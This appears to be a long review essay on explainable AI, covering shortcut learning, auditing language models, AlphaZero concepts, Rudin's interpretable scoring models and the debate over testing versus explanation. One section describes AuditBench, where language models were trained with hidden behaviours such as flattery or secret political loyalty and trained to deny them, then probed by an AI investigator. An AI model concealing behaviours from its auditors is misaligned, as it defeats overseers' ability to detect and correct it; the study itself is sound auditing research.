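These results are consistent with the horse case, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had heat maps for the whole collection, including the many horses with tags, and SpRAy grouped those separately. A developer is therefore more likely to find an unknown fault by grouping explanations of many images than by studying a few. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, applied this idea to sound. They trained classifiers on recordings with and without spurious correlations and searched the explanations for recurring sounds. Their method reliably uncovered the faults, such as a model's use of laughter to detect applause.

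Grouping won't help if the attributions miss the fault in every image. Blur is one such fault, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives sensitivity to geometric changes as another. The same paper warns that larger models and training without human labels don't remove spurious correlations. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used purpose-built explanation methods and found these correlations to be widespread in models trained without labels.

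### Planted and natural faults in language models

A language model's faults can be harder to describe than a tag in a corner. For *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to admit to it. Another AI system, the investigator, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

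With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model writes many fragments of text and the model under investigation continues them.

Tools that examine or change a model's internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against admitting it. On comparable models that had learned from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. Some tools produced relevant evidence, but the investigator ignored them, couldn't tell useful output from noise or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. Similarly, the quality testers noticed that the heat maps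 were wrong but still recommended the model.

Planted faults may also differ from those that arise naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied mistakes and oddities that language models produced on their own. In one case, the model Gemma had to explain a short function that returns a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. An AI investigator showed that the names caused the mistake by changing them to "a" and "b", after which Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30 answers.

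Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another AI system to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the original conversation and, in some runs, access to one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted faults. Their output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other.

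This counts against those three tools as debugging aids, but it doesn't show that explanations can't help developers find faults. The statement that the names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's error is itself an explanation, and a developer could act on it. The investigator found it by editing the input and measuring the result, which is also how Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault in the horse classifier. Such an investigation costs about one or two dollars. By the standard of Orgad and colleagues, a tool that reads a model's internals has to find something that these cheap experiments miss.

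### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

When a model outperforms people, an unfamiliar pattern inside it may be knowledge that people lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had not been trained on human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans don't have.

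The researchers represented each concept as a list of numbers *v*, which defines a direction in the network's internal activity. If *z* is the activity for a chess position, the product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. For each concept, the researchers looked for a *v* that made *v* · *z* higher along the continuation AlphaZero chose than along worse ones, while using as few of the network's units as possible. They concentrated on positions where a strong version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one chose different moves.

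This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and tested whether that version improved on new ones. To ensure that the weaker version had not already learned the concept, they required it to choose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions before training. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. To check for novelty, they tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

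Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
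| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent to advance a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen and still come out ahead.

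The grandmasters may have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters might simply have looked harder for strange moves. The researchers checked for this kind of effect with the AI student, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen for a concept. They could have made a similar comparison for the grandmasters by using random positions to teach some concepts, but the four grandmasters had time for only a limited number of puzzles.

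The grandmasters also never received an explanation in words. The researchers used explanation methods to choose what to teach, but the grandmasters worked out the ideas themselves from examples. The researchers found the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying them.

Chess is an unusually safe subject for this kind of learning because AlphaZero's results show that its ideas generally work. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a diagnostic model has no such assurance. The pattern might be an unknown sign of disease or an artifact of a particular hospital's scanner, and the doctor would need new patients or an experiment to find out which.

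## The view that important decisions need models people can read directly

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a model, so a doctor who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a diagnostic model may also have to check whether the model really contains it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that hospitals, courts and lenders should avoid this problem by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. People can read these models without a separate explanation.

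### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation is simpler than a black-box model and can't replace it, the explanation must be wrong about the model for some inputs. If it always matched what the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead.

A bank might explain its neural network's decisions with a short formula that matches them for 900 of 1,000 applicants. For the other 100, the formula would explain a decision the network didn't make. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such an explanation, because they can't know when it is right. This slightly overstates the problem, since the bank can run both and discard the explanation whenever they disagree. But comparing decisions won't detect cases where the formula and the network both reject an applicant based on different factors.

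Rudin thinks this happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race helped to predict the scores after allowing for age and criminal record, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal record, so race may have helped the linear model only by compensating for nonlinear patterns it couldn't represent.

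An explanation can also be true without being complete. If the bank tells an applicant that a lower debt ratio would have secured the loan, it can confirm this by running the network again. Rudin replies that a partial explanation may give too little information. In her example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as a heat map of the evidence that it shows a flute. Both may correctly mark the parts of the image the network used, but neither explains why it answered "husky". Her argument therefore proves that a simple explanation of a complicated model is either wrong somewhere or incomplete, but not that the missing part matters to the person asking.

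### Points and rules

Many inherently interpretable models look like something a person wrote by hand. The following scoring table, which Rudin reproduces, predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
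| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points and a risk of 26.9%.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the facts and the points. It looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

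average error + λ × number of facts used,

where the error is the same measure that logistic regression uses, and λ sets the price of each extra fact. This is a hard search. With 20 candidate facts and 21 possible values for each, there are about 3 × 10^26 tables. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression would be much quicker, but according to Rudin it tends to give inaccurate tables. RiskSLIM can find the best table, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of facts is moderate. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a table by hand.

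A related algorithm, CORELS, produces lists of rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules, so with λ = 0.01 an extra rule has to cut errors by at least one percentage point. From data on Broward County, Florida, it produced this list in under a minute:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
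3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that its rates of false alarms and missed arrests in Broward County were similar to those of this list. The long questionnaire also creates more chances for typing errors. If clerks get each entry wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. With the short list, they could see immediately that it isn't included.

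The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it. Her evidence that complexity adds little accuracy comes from other studies, in which readable models predicted recidivism about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

Being readable doesn't make the rules fair either. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has only one offence on his record. A defence lawyer can see this in seconds and object, but somebody still has to decide whether the objection is justified.

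### Why asthma looked like good news

A scoring table can only add fixed amounts. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) replaces these with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, each x is an input, and each f is a curve that the training program fits to the data. The bank's simple formula was a GAM whose curves were all straight lines, so every late payment lowered the score by 0.8. If the curve can bend, the first late payment might lower the score by 0.2 and the third by 1.5. A loan officer can read each amount off a graph and add them up to get the model's exact score. A GA2M also includes terms for pairs of inputs, such as f(late payments, debt), which people can view as heat maps.

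*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used GA2Ms to revisit a problem from the mid-1990s. A large project had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system learned readable rules, including one that predicted a *lower* risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

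The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Since the data recorded deaths after treatment, it didn't show who would be in danger without it, which the hospitals needed to know. Hospitals relying on a model that followed this pattern might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive.

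The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they rejected the networks because they had no good way to find other faults of this kind. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change the weight it gave to asthma by hand.

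Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its asthma term showed the same pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The strange shape of another curve led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had recorded normal rates as zero.

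The GA2M was also accurate. A common measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The GA2M scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the GA2M roughly matched the network.

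Finding the fault was easier than correcting it. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the model treats asthmatics like other patients with the same readings, which probably still underestimates their risk. The doctor can raise the term instead, but can't work out the right value from the data, because so few asthmatics went without intensive care. Correcting the term may also lower the model's score on the old test data, which contain the same misleading pattern, so a hospital that went by test scores alone could choose the more dangerous model.

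### Many good models for the same data

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let them correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model of credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well as black boxes on the data, and one of them won a prize.

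She also gives a general reason to expect accurate readable models. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small margin. A limited amount of data often can't settle which of many different models is best, so this set may be large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

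This is a conjecture, and it is more plausible for loans than for photographs. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness, that no application form records. Even the best model will make many mistakes, so a simple one may not do much worse. A clear photograph of a horse, by contrast, leaves little doubt about what it shows, so a simple model that often gets such photographs wrong will do much worse than the best one.

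Two models that are each right about 800 of 1,000 loan applicants can disagree about as many as 400 of them. This is awkward for the argument, because a readable model can show refused applicants exactly why it refused them, but not why the bank chose it over an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. Rudin sees the freedom to choose between such models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

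### What readable models cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons show that the trade-off between performance and interpretability is often small for tabular data, but they don't rule it out. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

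*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, which compares carefully tuned models on 51 datasets. Its readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GA2M that builds its curves from many small decision trees. Models are rated by how often they beat each other, using the Elo system from chess. The table gives results for tuned models that combine several settings.

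| Model | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM (readable) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 1201 | 14.9% |

The ratings imply that RealMLP would beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. The last column shows that the best method for each dataset had, on average, an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, for example, cutting the remaining 0.20 by that share would raise the AUC to about 0.83. A hospital might accept the EBM's higher error to find faults like the asthma rule, but a lender with millions of customers might not.

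The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were best at predicting quantities, with symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, close behind. Plain linear models did much worse. On yes-or-no questions, EBMs had a slight lead, but most of the other methods had no stable ranking. A poor result from one readable model therefore doesn't show that a bank needs a black box.

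Rudin proposes two rules. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models varies so much between datasets, and it would give regulators the figures they need to apply the stronger one.

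These comparisons also assume that people can read the winning GAMs. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and heat maps of EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check. BAM restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or valley. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms.

### Concepts for images

Points and curves are of little use for photographs, because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. A *concept bottleneck model* therefore works in two steps:

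image → concept scores → answer

A neural network first scores a picture of a bird for concepts such as "curved beak" and "red wing". A second model then predicts the species from these scores alone. People can't read the first network, but they can compare its scores with the picture. If the picture shows a straight beak, they can correct the "curved beak" score and see whether the predicted species changes.

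Models that people can read directly can be accurate. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes one that uses a small set of selected concepts. It matched a black-box model on most of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on two others. But accuracy doesn't show that the model's concept scores mean what their names suggest.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined this problem on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They gave classifiers the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, and the best classifier identified species with only 37.5% accuracy, compared with the more than 70% reported for widely used concept models. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the annotations contain mistakes and a photograph contains more information than a yes or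 no for each concept. But when they restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, because much of the information had come from elsewhere in the picture.

Even the restricted models often used a bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail. This works in training because the standard labels give every bird of a species the same concepts, including ones a particular photograph doesn't show. A model can recognise the species first and then fill in the concepts. If a person then corrects the wing score, the second step may treat the correction as evidence about the whole species, so the correction may not have the effect the person intended.

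Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The answer is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. However, a deep network still computes the similarities, and a user may not know whether a match is based on the head's shape or its colour.

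### Too many terms to read

Biecek and Samek reject the division of models into readable ones and black boxes. They argue that a model with as few as ten parameters can be hard to analyse, and that calling a model transparent creates the illusion that it is correct and unbiased. Rudin agrees that interpretability is a matter of degree, and the asthma rule shows that a readable model can be dangerously wrong. She claims that people can find such faults more easily in readable models. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people do notice them.

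Size is a more serious difficulty. Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model with 56 terms, few enough for doctors to examine every one. They also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient. It was almost exactly as accurate as the best black box they tried, but it had 4,456 terms. Instead of presenting the whole model, they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

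A doctor can still get a faithful explanation of one prediction from this model, since usually fewer than a hundred terms matter for any one patient. But researchers found the asthma rule by reading a whole model. Reading all 4,456 terms in this one would take about 150 hours at two minutes per term. A hospital could pay for that once before using the model on thousands of patients, but would have to repeat much of the work after retraining.

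No readable model comes close to large language models at open-ended language tasks such as drafting a contract or writing software. Rudin's case doesn't depend on one, because it concerns high-stakes decisions and most of her examples use data in tables. A bank could use a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from documents, then use a scoring table to decide. An employee could check each extracted figure against the documents, much as a birdwatcher checks a concept score. This wouldn't work if the decision depended on something that can't be reduced to a few checkable facts, such as whether a witness's account is coherent.

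Some people reject Rudin's position even for medicine. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This argument is strong if a black box saves more lives, but to know whether it does, the hospital has to measure what happens to patients when doctors follow the model. The pneumonia data couldn't show that, because they recorded only what happened when doctors followed their own judgement.

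## The view that tested performance can take the place of explanation

If a hospital finds that more patients survive when doctors follow a black-box model, it has a good reason to keep using the model, even if no one can explain it. Some philosophers, doctors and computer scientists conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, or can replace it. They argue against different goals of explainable AI, and most of their arguments leave some use for explanations.

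### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument of this kind in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still can't say for certain why lithium stabilises mood. London's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that rigorous tests have shown to work, even if nobody can explain why it works.
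2. Where people know little about the underlying causes, as in much of medicine, such tests are better evidence than a plausible explanation.
3. Researchers can test the accuracy of an AI system too.
4. Doctors may therefore use an accurate system that nobody can explain, and choosing a less accurate one because it is readable puts patients at risk.

The history of breast surgery supports the second premise. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this plausible theory was false.

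London argues against the idea that people must understand a system before they can trust it. The argument is also a reason not to use Rudin's readable models wherever they are less accurate. It is weaker in fields such as structural engineering, where London says experts know the causes well enough to explain their decisions.

In London's reading of the asthma case, the pneumonia models correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who could go without that care. London would approve each system only for the tasks on which researchers have validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

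This is a good diagnosis, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ. The pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read the rule. A trial that sent low-risk patients home might also have exposed the problem, but only after asthmatics had died. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. They regard the choice between testing and explaining as a false dichotomy, since a hospital can do both.

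Critics also question the comparison with drugs. Trial participants often differ from the patients doctors treat, and trial results go out of date. Medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control.

Drugs are also more stable than AI systems. A pill keeps the same ingredients after approval, and pharmacologists usually know something about what those ingredients do. A company can retrain its model overnight, and a hospital can replace the scanner that supplies its images. Health authorities also collect reports of a drug's side effects for years. London asks for similar monitoring of AI, with trials against standard care and repeated audits as conditions change. The need for monitoring is therefore consistent with London's view, but it means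 that one successful trial is not enough.

Patients rarely read trials themselves. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people trust paracetamol, whose mechanism is partly unknown, because they trust the institutions that test and approve it. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) make the same point about vaccines. For a model that reads chest X-rays, they want hospitals to restrict its use without a doctor, document each diagnosis and let patients consult a human expert. Under this approach, patients don't have to understand a neural network, but they still have to judge whether the hospital and the regulator deserve their trust.

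### Aims that have other solutions

*Against Interpretability* (2020), by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, argues against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. Krishnan says people usually want it as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. If they can achieve these ends without interpreting the model, treating its opacity as the problem needlessly rules out good solutions. Krishnan concludes that people should discuss these ends directly. The paper also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical method has achieved it.

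Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, compares giving a causal account of a neural network to answering "Why do you think so?" by describing how your neurons fire. The description may be true, but it gives no reason to accept the belief.

How far the argument goes depends on the aim. For the bank in the earlier examples, the alternatives might look like this:

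| Aim | Means that needs no explanation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid discrimination | Compare refusals and errors across groups | Groups that nobody thought to compare |
| Correct a wrong record | Show applicants all the data the bank used | Which entry affected the decision |
| Know when to rely on the model | Measure its errors for different kinds of applicant | Applicants unlike any in the test |
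| Repair a fault | Change the input and measure the result | Faults that nobody suspects |

The alternatives to explanation work well for problems that people can name in advance. Explanations may be more useful for suggesting what to look for, as the heat maps did when they revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. This is compatible with Krishnan's position, which Pedeferri quotes as making no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". *EIS II*, a post on AI safety, also draws on Krishnan and treats interpretability as one of several tools for learning about a model.

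### Reassurance about one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, criticize the narrower goal of helping a doctor decide whether to believe a model's output about a particular patient. Suppose a heat map highlights a kidney. The model may be responding to something else in the same part of the image, such as a trace left by the scanner. The heat map shows which part of the image affected the output, but not what in that part mattered. The doctor guesses that the model used the same evidence a doctor would, and feels reassured without good grounds. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation instead.

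Developers can still use explanations under this argument. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can look for these problems by comparing thousands of heat maps, which a doctor with a single patient's heat map cannot do.

Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes research in which heat maps were worse than clinicians at locating disease on medical images. When a heat map marks the wrong area, a doctor who has only that picture can't tell whether the heat map or the model is wrong.

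The argument is less convincing for data that aren't images. Cinà and colleagues point out that entries in a health record, such as a glucose level, are meaningful in themselves. If an explanation shows that a model treated a laboratory result as harmless, a doctor who finds it worrying has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* adds that doctors need such reasons to adapt a recommendation to the individual patient, especially when they disagree with the system. Both replies assume that the explanation is faithful. Sometimes a doctor may not need an explanation, because knowing whether the model received the patient's list of medicines may be enough to avoid counting a blood thinner twice.

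Anyone who defends explanations on the grounds that they protect patients should be willing to test that claim. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds that few prospective studies have examined whether explanations improve diagnoses or treatment decisions.

### Too much detail to explain

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, doubts that explanations of individual predictions can keep up with the size of models. Developers keep building larger models because they tend to perform better, but people can take in only a limited amount of information, and too much undermines an explanation. Any explanation short of a complete record of the computation leaves something out, and one of readable length must leave out more as models grow. Sarkar concludes that people may not get a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a very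 large model.

Suppose a readable explanation has room for 50 numbers. The bank's network has 12,301 parameters, or about 250 for each number in the explanation. A language model with 100 billion parameters has two billion for each. Pictures can hold more information than text, but they also have a limit.

If Sarkar is right, every goal that depends on understanding single predictions may be unachievable. Sarkar finds this less alarming than it sounds, because a model can be useful before anyone explains it, and even if it is wrong. For example, astronomers used epicycles to predict the movements of the planets accurately while believing that everything revolved around the Earth. People rarely want explanations for search suggestions. But Sarkar grants that explanation is crucial where errors can do serious harm, as in diagnosis or predicting reoffending.

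The argument is weak because an explanation can omit detail and still be satisfactory. In Sarkar's example, an employee who says "My bus was cancelled" explains why they are late while leaving out almost everything else that happened that morning. Sarkar also notes that physicists can model the flow of a liquid while ignoring its particles. As models gain parameters, explanations must leave out more, but it doesn't follow that they must leave out what a particular person needs to know.

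The size of datasets also makes testing difficult. Sarkar calculates that fifty people would need nearly 300 working days to check the labels of ImageNet's 14 million images, at 30 seconds per image. Researchers trained models on ImageNet for years without noticing that some of its labels for photographs of real people were slurs. If the test images have the same labels, a model that repeats a slur is scored as correct.

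### What a refused person is owed

A model's error rate doesn't explain why a bank refused a particular applicant a loan. If the applicant asks for reasons, the bank may truthfully reply that its model is right about 90% of applicants, but the applicant still won't know whether a mistaken entry in their data decided the case. Laws in Europe and the United States already require banks to give applicants more information than this.

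Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, raise this objection to London's view in the case of scarce medical resources, such as livers for transplantation. They agree that accuracy matters, because it helps doctors do the most good with the few livers available. But they think a fair distribution also needs a fair procedure, in which people can check for bias and hold someone accountable. An unexplainable model threatens the fairness of the procedure even if its results are good.

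Babic and colleagues reply that people are owed a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of what produced it. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. Similarly, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should hear why the ranking is morally defensible. The justification might refer to how urgently each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it.

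One of their own examples is a problem for this view. They imagine a readable and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less, so understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust. But people would find the rule only because they could read the algorithm. If a neural network had learned the same rule, the hospital could sincerely justify the ranking by need and expected survival without knowing that the car had affected it. Comparing the outcomes of patients with different cars would expose the rule, but only if someone thought to compare them. A justification has to fit the decision the system actually made, and checking that it does requires some evidence about which facts the system used.

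Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that patients must be able to see whether a treatment decision fits their own values. A model might recommend an operation because it maximises expected survival, while the patient cares more about remaining independent. The developer can give this reason by saying what the model is designed to maximise, even without being able to explain its computations.

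### When past performance is good evidence

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposes testing. The sides part on whether past performance is good evidence about the case at hand.

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), the philosopher Durán defends a form of the view that tested performance can take the place of explanation. He argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, a position called *computational reliabilism*. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A good record is therefore only one sign of reliability, along with sound technical methods, the competence of the people who built and used the algorithm, and scrutiny by other scientists.

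Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954, which means the network would rank a criminal above a non-criminal about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The network had therefore found a real pattern in the photographs. But Durán denies that this justifies believing anyone is a criminal because of their face, and doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied collection.

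Durán thinks transparency wouldn't help, because knowing which features produced an output doesn't show that the output is true. That seems right, but knowing the features can give people a reason to reject an output. Someone who learned that the network relied on the curve of a person's mouth would have good reason to distrust its track record. Durán concedes in a footnote that defenders of post-hoc explanations could argue along these lines.

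*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) develops the theory further by arguing that a system's reliability gives people *defeasible* reasons to act on its output, which are reasons that further evidence can overturn. The evidence of reliability concerns the context in which people use the system, so a change of context can weaken those reasons even if the model stays the same.

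Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people (all numbers here are invented). In a specialist clinic where 30 of every 100 patients have the disease, the model flags 27 of them and 7 healthy people, so about 79% of its alarms are correct. If a health service uses it to screen the public, and 20 of every 1,000 people have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct.

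An average can also hide differences within a single hospital. Suppose a model makes 60 mistakes on 1,000 test scans, 36 of them on the 900 scans from a new machine and 24 on the 100 from an old one. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but the relevant figure for a patient scanned on the old machine is that machine's 76%. The hospital can calculate this without any explanation of the model, provided someone thinks to separate the results by machine.

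Past performance is most reliable as evidence when conditions are stable, new cases resemble the tested ones, and people soon learn whether each answer was right. A model that reads scans in the hospital that tested it, with the same equipment and regular follow-up, comes close to meeting these conditions. Lending is a harder case because a recession can change who repays, and the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

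Testing can't easily rule out rare but serious failures in any kind of system. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, a standard statistical estimate puts its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 serious failures in a million uses. General-purpose language models are even harder to test, because users give them tasks that no tester anticipated.

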